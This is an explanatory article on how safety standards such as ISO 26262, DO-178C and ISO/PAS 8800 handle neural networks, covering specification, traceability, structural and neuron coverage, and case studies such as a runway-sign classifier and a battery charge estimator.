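The higher of the two testing scores, 0.97, depends on a complete specification, which Salay and Czarnecki define as one that allows exactly one output for every legal input. A partial specification allows at least one and may leave some uncertainty. A pedestrian classifier takes an array of pixels and answers yes or no, so a complete specification would have to give the answer for every possible image.

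One way to attempt this is to look for sufficient and necessary conditions. A sufficient condition guarantees that something is a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki suggest having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and upright. This doesn't cover someone in a wheelchair, someone with one arm, or someone whose head is hidden behind a parked van. Every pedestrian meets a necessary condition, such as their example of being less than eight feet tall, but dogs and letterboxes meet that one too. Even with more conditions of either kind, some images will always satisfy the necessary ones without satisfying the sufficient ones, including many of the cases in which a detector is most likely to fail. Even the height limit is only very likely to hold, since a tall parent with a child on their shoulders comes close to it.

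Even a perfect list of body parts would not fully specify "pedestrian", because nobody has a complete definition of a leg in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem. They also cite psychological evidence that people cannot fully define such categories by rules and rely on examples as well. Willers and colleagues at Bosch, a car-parts supplier, likewise conclude that nobody can specify how pedestrians appear in the data, in all their variety, well enough for a rule-based program always to recognise them. They add that people find it hard to guess which images will cause trouble, because people divide a scene into objects, lighting and weather, while a network works with correlations between pixel values.

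Part of the left arm of the V-model still works for a neural network. Salay and colleagues point out that "identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement, because engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone and it covers every pedestrian. Engineers can also write careful requirements for the training and test photographs and check that the collection meets them. The problem arises at the lower level, where a programmer would normally turn the requirement into detailed behaviour. There, the training set takes the place of a specification, but it covers only the images in it, while a specification covers every input of a certain kind, perhaps infinitely many. Training does not count as verification either, because it fits the network to those same images.

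Salay and Czarnecki propose a new rule that would require developers to use a conventional program instead of a neural network whenever the safety requirement can be completely specified. They think "detect obstacles within 10 metres" meets this condition because radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can find solid objects without classifying them. A car that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian, even though "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't be completely specified.

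This works well for emergency braking at short range, although "obstacle" may be harder to specify than they suggest. Somebody has to decide whether the car should brake for a plastic bag or a cloud of spray, and a car that brakes for both will cause rear-end collisions. Other functions depend on what kind of object the obstacle is. A car should leave more room for a pedestrian than for a traffic cone, because a pedestrian may step into the road. Salay and Czarnecki also mention a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which one is a person.

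Where developers do need a network, Salay and Czarnecki would replace the complete specification with the strongest possible partial specification and requirements for the data. The partial specification can include invariants, which are rules that certain changes to the input should not affect the output. If *F* is the classifier and *g* is a function that moves the content of an image one pixel to the right, then *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every image *I*. Adding snow to the scene should not affect the output either. Such rules are useful because each of them covers every image, including those that nobody has collected. But they only constrain how the answers for different images relate to each other, so a classifier that always answers "no" satisfies all of them.

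### Choosing a more readable model

Salay and Czarnecki also wrote two rules on model choice, the closest their adaptation of Part 6 comes to design guidance for networks. The first, MLMS1, is to choose the most interpretable type of model that is expressive enough to implement the function correctly. A team that chooses a less interpretable model than necessary must justify this in the safety case. The second, MLMS2, is to choose a model whose structure supports the partial specification, as long as this does not conflict with MLMS1.

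MLMS1 permits a less interpretable model only to the extent that a correct implementation requires it. This would rule out using a deep network to calculate braking force from speed and distance, because the network would be much harder to inspect than a formula and no more useful. It is harder to say what the rule requires for pedestrian detection. Researchers have detected pedestrians with more interpretable models, such as deformable part models, which represent a body as a set of connected parts. If such a model misses more people than a deep network does, developers have to weigh interpretability against accuracy. MLMS1 was supposed to work around the lack of a complete specification, but without one, "correct" is not fully defined for a pedestrian detector.

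The standard example for MLMS2 is the convolutional network, which Salay and Czarnecki recommend where an object's position should not affect the classification. The design favours this property but does not guarantee it for the trained network as a whole. Pooling layers keep only some positions in each grid, so moving a photograph by one pixel can change which values they keep. Willers and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that image shifts are among the things that can make a network fail.

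Neither rule covers the number or size of the layers. Salay and Czarnecki treat the network's topology as a setting that developers adjust during validation, by comparing how well different versions handle data outside the training set. Engineers already chose network architectures in much the same way.

Methods that explain a trained network could reduce the need for a simpler one. Some approximate the network with a decision tree, while others mark the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer. Salay and Czarnecki accept such methods as possible evidence, but not explanations from systems trained to justify an answer as a person would. Those explanations may be easier to follow, but they do not describe how the network reached its answer. Salay and Czarnecki also propose requiring developers to analyse why each test passed or failed, since a network can get the right answer for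 the wrong reason. For example, it might use a picture's average brightness to detect pedestrians because the two happen to be correlated in one set of photographs.

### The Swedish workshops

Borg and colleagues brought researchers together with engineers from Volvo Cars, the truck maker Volvo and two Swedish engineering firms for six workshops. The participants, who used a camera-based animal detector as a simple shared example, concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks) and that closing the gap would probably require new standards rather than updates to the existing one.

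The participants left several questions open, which show how far the problem reaches beyond individual rules:

- Is a network a software unit or a component made of several units?
- How much of a network do the tests have to exercise before the coverage is sufficient?
- Which measures of accuracy should go into the requirements?
- Can engineers treat a wrong classification like a hardware failure, and use the target values that ISO 26262 sets for hardware?

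They also reported that, in their experience, developers usually start from a well-known network architecture and adjust it by trial and error until it suits the problem. This makes it difficult to apply any rule that calls for a written reason for each design decision.

Borg and colleagues supplemented the workshops with a survey of 49 practitioners in July and August 2017. Twenty worked in the car industry and fourteen in aerospace. Of the 49, 29 said their organisations found it particularly hard to verify and validate features based on machine learning, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared for it. Respondents rated simulated test cases as the most promising solution and put process guidelines near the bottom. They were recruited through the researchers' own network and LinkedIn, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The survey is therefore good evidence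 of how unprepared the industry felt in 2017, but weaker evidence of which solutions work.

ISO 26262 allows hardware a very low rate of random failures because hardware wears out, but it makes no such allowance for software. As Salay and Czarnecki read Part 6 of the standard, each failure on a software test case is serious at every ASIL and needs careful assessment, because programmers can eliminate every error they know about. A neural network that detects pedestrians normally fails on some of its test photographs, and retraining it to fix those failures may create errors on other photographs.

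Treating the errors as hardware failures would solve the problem of principle but leave a numerical one. The usual ASIL D target for random hardware failures is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A car that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so the target would allow less than one dangerous mistake in 3.6 trillion images. The comparison is rough, because a detector that misses someone in one image often finds them in the next, but no developer has a test set close to that size.

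Later work has mostly accepted the mismatch and argued about which standard should cover such errors. The scope statement in BSI's *Road vehicles. Functional safety. Product development at the software level* says that ISO 26262 does not address the nominal performance of systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing has broken. Willers and colleagues therefore place missed objects under another standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limitations of a system working as designed. This makes it easier for a network to comply with Part 6 of ISO 26262, which then has to cover only ordinary faults in the code and the computer. But a team could then complete every design table in Part 6 without having shown that the network detects pedestrians.

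## Why is a neural network hard to fit into the avionics standard DO-178C?

DO-178C has far fewer rules than ISO 26262 on the form of code. It has no table recommending strong cohesion or small interfaces, and it leaves developers to write their own design and coding standards, which they must then follow. Its main requirement is that developers document the links from what the software must do, through its design, to each line of code and each test. Short, tidy code lets a pedestrian detector meet most of Part 6 of ISO 26262, but it does not help much with DO-178C, because the design has to account for the program's behaviour.

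### From requirement to code and back

A high-level requirement for an airliner might be to warn the crew when airspeed exceeds the maximum operating speed. Developers refine this into a software architecture and low-level requirements. The architecture divides the job among components, such as one that reads the airspeed sensors and one that decides whether to sound the warning, and defines the interfaces between them. The low-level requirements specify the details of each component, such as averaging the last five readings, comparing the average with the limit, and ignoring a sensor that reports a fault. DO-178C defines low-level requirements as those from which a programmer can write the source code "without further information". *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) starts from this definition.

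Engineers link the requirements, code and tests to one another in both directions. According to Aravantinos and Diehl, a trace from code is typically a comment above a function with the number of the requirement it implements. They think tracing is useful because it makes people look for a justification. An engineer who cannot find a requirement for a piece of code may have found a function nobody asked for, and a requirement with no code has often been forgotten. DO-178C does not fix the order of the work, so a team may write the code first as long as the final documents agree with each other.

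Annex A lists six objectives for checking the software architecture. At levels A to C, the architecture must not conflict with the high-level requirements, its components must fit together consistently, and it must follow the developer's design standards. At levels A and B only, the target computer (the one on the aircraft) must be able to run it, and engineers must be able to verify it. At levels A to D, the developer must confirm any partitioning, which stops a fault in one program from disturbing another on the same computer.

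A network does well on the architecture objectives if its layers count as components. The first layer of VGG-16 puts out 64 channels and the second expects 64, so they are consistent. Engineers cannot verify an architecture with unlimited recursion, for example, but VGG-16 has no recursion. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) see no need to break a network into components, since it is a simple sequence of arithmetic operations and can stand as a single component. Either way, a network with random weights would do equally well on these objectives.

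### The missing low-level requirements

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, worked through DO-178C for a network that finds and reads airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The high-level requirements are fairly easy to write. For example, the system must handle signs 10 to 16 metres away in fair weather, rain, snow and fog. The low-level requirements would have to explain how to get from each pixel's brightness to the right answer, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code. Nobody can write them, for much the same reasons that nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like.

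Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this difficulty comes from the function the network performs rather than from neural networks as such. If engineers could divide sign recognition into well-defined smaller problems, they could program the solutions by hand instead of training a network. Developers turn to training when that approach has failed, as in computer vision, where networks outperformed decades of human engineering.

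The argument is convincing for vision but does not cover every airborne network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that gives the right answer but needs a lot of computing power, so engineers could presumably check the network against the algorithm on any number of inputs. But they still could not say which requirement any particular weight serves. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel call this the "traceability issue" and consider it practically impossible to match automatically tuned weights to specific functions.

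### Tracing the data and the decisions

Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing the low-level requirements and the software architecture with what a deep-learning framework needs to produce the network, namely the training dataset, the network architecture and the "learning configuration". The learning configuration is their name for everything else that influences training, including the loss function, the random starting values and the versions of the software and hardware. With this information, a developer should be able to reproduce the network exactly.

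They also split the source code into the part that people write, which runs the layers, and the weights, which they regard as values in memory rather than code. The low-level requirements and low-level tests both disappear. A labelled test set replaces the high-level tests, although nobody can expect a network to pass every test in it.

Training images are hard to link to requirements in a useful way. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in towns, every image in the dataset shows a town, so linking each image to that requirement doesn't justify including it. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a "domain coverage model", which divides towns into situations such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and they link each image to one of these. A situation with too many images is probably defined too broadly to explain why any of them is there, and one with too few is probably defined too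 narrowly for anyone to cover. They don't specify how many images are too many or too few.

The runway-sign developers did something similar in practice. They tagged each image with the data requirements it meets, and a tool collected the tags in a table. The published table has 552 images with a distance tag, including 96 in fog and 48 in snow. The four weather tags add up to only 480, so 72 images apparently have no weather tag. Tracing should reveal gaps like this, which would be hard to notice by looking through the pictures.

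These links still don't connect to the weights. A framework could record which images influenced each weight most, but Aravantinos and Diehl reject this because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron, so a reviewer would learn nothing from the record. They propose tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Developers arrive at a design by trial and error, so they can justify a version only by showing that it did better than the last one. Each version should therefore link to its predecessor and the predecessor's score, measured by a single metric that suits the function. A metric for a car might allow another car to be mistaken for a pedestrian, but not the reverse.

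They admit that developers could cheat by submitting only the final network and claiming that it was their first attempt. Requiring developers to start with a network from an approved list of simple ones would not prevent this, since they could hide all the versions between the first and the last. Limiting the size of each step, such as to one extra layer at a time, might prevent it, but some designs only improve after several added layers, and every step before that would look like a failure. The proposal also assumes that the dataset never changes, but they say it does in most real cases in fields such as automated driving. The proposal does not cover networks first trained for another task, and it could force suppliers to reveal trade secrets.

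SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference, rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the three anonymous reviews at the end of it. One reviewer thought the restrictions made the paper less useful in practice but expected it to start a good discussion. Another praised the linking of versions to scores but objected that the links from requirements to data do "not give any confidence that a trained DNN will fulfill" those requirements. The third found the idea rough and immature, with no concrete metric and no evaluation.

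The objection about confidence is probably the most serious. In ordinary software, a reviewer can read a low-level requirement and judge whether it serves the high-level one. With a neural network, a reviewer who has the complete history of trials might learn that version 12 scored better than version 11, but not what version 12 will do with a sign half covered in snow.

### One run can cover all the code

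Under DO-178C, testers first check that their tests cover every requirement and then measure how much of the code those tests run, as *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains. This second measure, called structural coverage, is used to find problems other than wrong answers. If the tests never run some of the code, either a requirement is missing or the program does something that nobody specified.

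The required coverage measure gets stricter from level C to level A. Hardware AI Review's *Can You Certify AI and Machine Learning Components Under DO-178C?* lists statement coverage for level C, decision coverage for B, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for A. Statement coverage means the tests run every statement. Decision coverage means every decision comes out both true and false. MC/DC also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision independently affects its outcome.

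The overspeed warning might sound if the aircraft is too fast and the sensor is valid, or if the pilot presses a test button. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Too fast | Sensor valid | Button pressed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | On |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Off |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | On |

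Tests 1 and 2 differ only in speed, and the warning changes, so speed affects the warning independently. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the sensor, and tests 3 and 4 for the button. Decision coverage needs only tests 1 and 2, and code that omitted the sensor check would pass both.

The code for a network with 300 ReLU units can handle all of them in a loop with one branch. A unit is on if its output is positive and off if it is zero. An input that switches at least one unit on and at least one off takes the branch both ways, so a single run gives full statement and decision coverage. It also gives full MC/DC, because the branch has only one condition.

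That run exercises very little of the network's behaviour. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and a different pattern of on and off units generally gives a different sum. There are up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. The actual number is much lower for a small network with few inputs. If the 300 units formed a single layer fed by five sensor readings, each unit would switch on or off at a flat boundary in five-dimensional space, and 300 boundaries can divide that space into at most

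C(300,0) + C(300,1) + … + C(300,5) ≈ 20 billion

regions, where C(300,*i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* boundaries from 300. One run visits one region.

This comparison is slightly unfair to networks, since an ordinary program with 300 separate branches can also have 2^300 paths. MC/DC requires testers to take each branch both ways but not to try every path, and somebody wrote each branch to meet a requirement. If a programmer rewrote the network's loop as 300 separate lines, DO-178C would require tests that switch every unit both on and off. The network would behave exactly as before, so its coverage depends on how the programmer writes the loop.

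Pei and colleagues reported in *DeepXplore* (2017) that one randomly chosen input achieved 100 per cent code coverage of a neural network. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that developers can easily reach the required structural coverage but learn almost nothing from it, and that they cannot show that their tests cover the low-level requirements, because nobody can tell which tests correspond to which weights.

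### Measuring neurons instead of statements

As a replacement, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as the equivalent of statement coverage. In the 300-unit network, two inputs could be enough for full neuron coverage if one activated half the units and the other activated the rest.

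Other researchers have defined stricter measures:

- K-multisection coverage divides the range of values that each neuron produced on the training data into *k* sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach.
- Neuron boundary coverage counts values above or below that range.
- Top-*k* coverage counts the neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test.
- Sign-sign coverage adapts MC/DC. It asks whether a change in the sign of one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer, as *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) explains. With the 300 units in six layers of 50, there are 5 × 50 × 50 = 12,500 such pairs to test.

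*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates several of these coverage measures, including the version of MC/DC for networks, and applies it to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft.

It is unclear what a good neuron coverage score means. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images in a standard set of handwritten digits reached only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent coverage on three networks, while *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100 per cent. Both results can be right because coverage depends on the network and on the threshold for counting a neuron as active, but this makes it difficult to write a required percentage into a standard. *Towards Improved Testing* also found that networks still made errors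 on unusual inputs after the tests had reached full coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title, so a team cannot assume that raising its coverage score makes its network more robust.

Even a measure that did predict defects could not replace structural coverage in DO-178C, which testers use to find code that no requirement explains. No requirement explains any individual neuron, so a neuron that stays off during testing is no more suspicious than one that switches on. In the NASA memorandum *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) suggest checking how well the data and the network's input space cover the requirements. They also ask for traceability, but only "where applicable".

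### The industry's gap analysis

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint working group in 2019 to deal with these problems. Its first publication was a gap analysis, which SAE International published as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and EUROCAE as ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). The analysis examines DO-178C along with the standards for aircraft systems and electronic hardware, and lists the concerns that a new standard would have to address. As an information report, it adds no objectives that developers must meet.

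A slide in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) lists three assumptions in existing standards that machine learning does not meet. The first is that engineers work from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, whereas machine learning works from data. The second is that people design software for other people to understand and audit, but people cannot directly understand a complex trained model. The third is that source code traces to functional requirements, but the low-level design of a trained model does not trace to them.

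Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from the report. Gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour, which conventional testing is less likely to find. Engineers describe a network's performance with probabilities, but the systems around it are designed for definite behaviour, so the safety analysis of the whole aircraft has to account for the network's uncertainty. According to their summary, the report concludes that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The working group's new standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026, according to slides from ELISA (2026).

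### Why level D is easier

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel looked for a way to certify neural networks under the existing standards. They considered only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. In their scheme, training happens before the software process begins, and the software team receives the trained model as its low-level requirements. They based this on DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, which allows an engineer's model of a controller to serve as low-level requirements. A list of layers and weights meets the definition of a low-level requirement because a programmer can write the code from it without further information.

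It is still a requirement that no reviewer can check by reading. At level D this does not matter, because the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage do not apply there:

| DO-178C objective | Levels | Position of a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | A to D | Ordinary methods work |
| Low-level requirements exist | A to C | The trained model can take their place |
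| Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones | A to C | Nobody can make the links |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | A to C | No suitable measure exists |
| Tests run every statement | A to C | One run is enough, but shows little |
| Tests take every decision both ways | A and B | One run is usually enough |
| Tests achieve MC/DC | A | The same as for decisions |

Level D still requires tests showing that the finished program meets its high-level requirements for normal inputs and handles abnormal ones. A network that missed most airport signs would fail these tests if the requirements set a minimum detection rate.

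The scheme depends on how the authority classifies the weights. DO-178C has a category for data files that change a program's behaviour without changing its code, such as configuration tables, and weights seem to fit it closely. But even at level D, developers have to show that such a file is correct and complete, which means verifying all the behaviour it produces. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel consider this impossible for a large network, so they do not put the weights in that category. An authority that did could reject the scheme at any level where DO-178C applies.

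Collins has shown that the FAA will accept a network at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company chose the cruising-altitude function because it only advises the pilot. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. They then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle new certification questions case by case. The agreement sets out how to show compliance but does not approve the product. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker who described the project said that the company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever the implementation. This approach suits level D because most objectives about the implementation apply only from level C upward.

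### What changes at level C

The later study by Dmitriev and colleagues tried to reach level C with a version of the runway-sign system that can warn the crew or brake automatically, for example if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. They examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D, and left out those for writing and checking source code. They report meeting 14 directly, many of them by testing the trained model or having colleagues review it. They covered another four, on testing the executable program, by testing the model instead.

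The study had no direct evidence for the other five objectives. Four concern things that nobody can usefully trace or measure in a network: derived low-level requirements (those that come from design choices rather than from a higher requirement), links from low-level to high-level requirements, test coverage of the low-level requirements, and statement coverage. The fifth is coverage of how components exchange data and control each other. The study's table indicates that ordinary analysis could meet this objective, but the study did not include it.

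They justify all five by changing the system around the network. The system runs two different networks side by side and blocks the output when the networks disagree. They argue that this allows each network to be rated at level D inside a level C system. The evidence comes from flight simulator images rather than aircraft cameras, and no authority has approved the system.

This argument may not satisfy EASA. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency does not allow a machine-learning component a lower assurance level simply because it is part of a larger system. If EASA applied that policy here, each network would have to meet the level C objectives itself, including links from low-level to high-level requirements, which nobody can supply.

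## What does newer automotive guidance say about designing a network?

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024, six years after the current edition of ISO 26262. It covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. As a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), it needed less agreement among ISO's members than a full International Standard. It describes how to argue that a trained component is safe but gives very little guidance on the network's layers.

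### One detector, three documents

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts two existing standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on a system's awareness of its surroundings, so ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

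According to Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model, including its weights and settings, and the AI system that contains it. Other components of that system, such as code that resizes the camera image, stay under ISO 26262. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, adds that developers must still meet ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and ordinary programming errors. A team that follows ISO/PAS 8800 therefore can't just treat the convolution code as the "unit" and meet the ten unit design rules, because it must also argue that the weights are safe.

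A network with a low ASIL can still fall under ISO/PAS 8800. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Qualcomm describe a car that offers hands-off driving on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a road beside the motorway for the motorway, the driver accepts the offer, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. Under ISO 26262 they rate this event QM, below ASIL A, partly because such situations are rare. ISO 21448 doesn't consider rarity at that step, so the developer must assess the remaining risk if the hazard could injure someone and drivers cannot always control it. They conclude that the network must follow ISO/PAS 8800 in full, but they assume the remaining risk is too high without showing it.

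*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) states that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. For ISO 26262, this agrees with the assessments by Salay and Czarnecki, who had to write their own rules for trained models. For ISO 21448, the statement is misleading, even if the exact words never occur there. Annex D.2 of the 2022 edition discusses machine learning, and ISO lists that passage among the material that ISO/PAS 8800 harmonises and extends. The paper's own table includes machine-learning insufficiencies among the topics ISO 21448 covers. The table also dates ISO/PAS 8800 to 2022 instead of 2024.

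### A life cycle built around an argument

ISO's introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 says that AI has too many uses, and is changing too fast, for the document to give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The document focuses instead on helping each project build its own assurance argument, and it sets out a life cycle that produces the evidence for that argument.

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, describes the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle in a use case published by BSI. His account of the requirements is second-hand but well informed, since he sits on the BSI committee that mirrors the ISO one. The vehicle's engineers analyse the hazards, a step ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover, and give the AI team safety requirements. The AI team refines these, defines the inputs the system has to handle, collects data, designs and trains the model, and tests it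 alone and then in the larger system. After the car goes on sale, the company monitors the AI system and, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, must approve it again after any modification.

ISO/PAS 8800 differs from the V-model in ISO 26262 in two important ways. First, unlike Part 6 of ISO 26262, it lets some known errors remain, as long as somebody deals with them elsewhere. The AI team must report any requirement that the network meets only for some inputs, so that the vehicle's engineers can narrow the operating conditions or add another sensor. Second, developers must trace each data requirement to a safety requirement, much as Aravantinos and Diehl proposed for aircraft, but they don't have to trace the weights to anything. The reviewer's objection to that proposal applies here too, so confidence in the trained network has to come from testing.

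Abbaspour and colleagues show what the refined requirements might look like for the motorway example. They derive nine, including these:

- Accuracy must fall by less than 1 per cent when the GPS position is off by 5 metres.
- The software must alert the driver and begin to slow the car within 100 milliseconds if its confidence that it is on a permitted road drops below 0.80.
- It must classify the road correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

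They offer these requirements only as a proof of concept, and the two parts of the last one conflict unless the limit of one refers to something other than single outputs. The software classifies the road at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours, so at 99 per cent accuracy it could be wrong 1,800 times. None of the nine requirements restricts the network's type, size or layers.

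### What clause 10 requires

Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800, on selecting AI technologies and "architectural and development measures", is where one would expect rules on network design. As Hawkins restates it, the developer must:

- justify that the chosen AI technologies and methods can meet the safety requirements;
- allocate those requirements to components;
- define sufficient measures, in the architecture, the development process or both, to make the components meet the requirements and to reduce the risk from their errors;
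- support the chosen combination of measures with an argument that it works;
- analyse the safety of the system's outputs and, where reasonably practicable, of its architectural elements;
- assess how differences between the development computers and the one in the car could affect safety.

Clause 10 includes some examples of measures, and Annex G covers them at more length. The contents list of a draft that ISO dated August 2024 shows the topics in that annex, and the published version keeps its title:

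| Kind of measure | Topics in the draft |
|---|---|
| Structure | Redundancy, analysis of AI architectures, identifying software units |
| Data | Inputs unlike the training data, gradual changes in the inputs, adding altered copies of images |
| Training | Hyperparameter tuning, robust learning, transfer learning, calibrating the model's confidence |
| Explanation | Checking which features the model uses, maps of the image areas that matter most, interpretable internal features |
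| Operation | Monitoring the environment, modifying the model |
| The car's computer | Optimising parameters and structure, distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one) |

Most of these measures concern the system around the network or the way developers train it. Hyperparameter tuning comes closest to addressing network architecture, since hyperparameters are settings developers choose, such as the number of layers. But tuning is trial and error, which engineers at the Swedish workshops already practised.

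Annex G is informative, so a developer can leave out any of these measures if the safety argument works without them. Annex F, which is also informative, covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks, a question the Swedish workshops left open.

ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning, but ISO writes in the scope statement that the document "does not focus on the details of any specific AI methods", and gives deep neural networks as the example. Suppose a team must choose between a pedestrian detector the size of VGG-16 and one a tenth as large. The smaller network would be easier to analyse and run faster, while the larger one might find more pedestrians. The team must justify its choice, but it has no rule for weighing these advantages and no definition of "sufficient" measures, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same network. ISO considers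 ISO 26262 enough for some AI technology, a category that corresponds to Class I in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a more general report on AI in safety functions, but a deep pedestrian detector is very unlikely to qualify.

### A traffic-sign detector

The network in Hawkins's use case has to find stop signs in video from a car's camera. The vehicle's engineers start from a limit on missed signs per 1,000 miles, which Hawkins leaves unspecified, and derive three requirements. When a stop sign on the car's path is within 80 metres, the network must detect it in 95 per cent of frames. When there is no sign, the probability that it correctly reports none must exceed 99 per cent in each frame. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

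Developers don't usually train or compare detectors on these terms, so Hawkins converts all three into a minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90. mAP combines how many of the reported signs are real, how many of the real signs the network finds, and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. The network must reach 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, sign damage and obstruction.

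Converting the requirements into a threshold on average precision loses information. A detector that never reports a false sign and finds 90 per cent of the real ones has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes. But if it misses signs equally often at all distances, it fails the original requirement to find 95 per cent of signs within 80 metres. Hawkins writes that developers must justify the threshold against all three requirements, but explains how only for the one on position.

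He chose a YOLO ("you only look once") detector and started with a network from an autonomous truck, reusing its weights. His reasons are that others have used YOLO successfully in automated driving, that trucks and cars see similar scenes, and that reuse greatly reduces the training effort. The first two are relevant to safety but fairly general, and he gives no scores for other kinds of detector. He also doesn't describe the images used to train the truck network, so the data requirements, which cover about 52,000 images from German roads, apply only to the second round of training.

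The developers then trained many candidate networks and kept those that met the two machine-learning requirements on held-out images. They chose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections, and logged the reason. They therefore justified the final design mostly by its test results, which they had only after building it.

People outside the development team assembled a separate set of verification images, with extra examples of the hardest conditions. The chosen network kept its mAP at 0.90 or above until artificial haze reached 0.5. Hawkins used DeepCert, which combines testing with formal verification, but does not say which produced this result. He also doesn't convert 0.5 into the fog levels in the requirement, which go up to "high", or give a figure for human drivers, although the stated aim was to match a competent one. He suggests the findings might lead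 to a new limit on the fog the system may operate in. That would be a sensible use of the life cycle, but it would restrict the car because of a weakness in the network.

### A battery gauge

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a much smaller problem. Their network estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and, in the worst case, catch fire. Because the system uses no camera or radar, they needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

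The conventional method adds up the charge flowing in and out, and corrects the total using the battery's voltage at rest and a physical model. Skoglund and colleagues justify using a network by saying that batteries behave in complex, non-linear ways, but they do not compare its accuracy with the conventional method's. Salay and Czarnecki's rule MLMS1, which favours the most interpretable model that performs well enough, would require that comparison.

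Skoglund and colleagues took the network ready-made from an earlier paper. It is an LSTM, a type of network that carries information forward from one reading to the next, and it makes each estimate from 300 successive readings. The evidence for both choices is that this version performed well in the earlier work, on uncorrupted data at 25°C. The training data covered only six discharge cycles and no charging, even though the danger arises during charging. They believe their results also illustrate what happens in cycles with charging, but did not test this.

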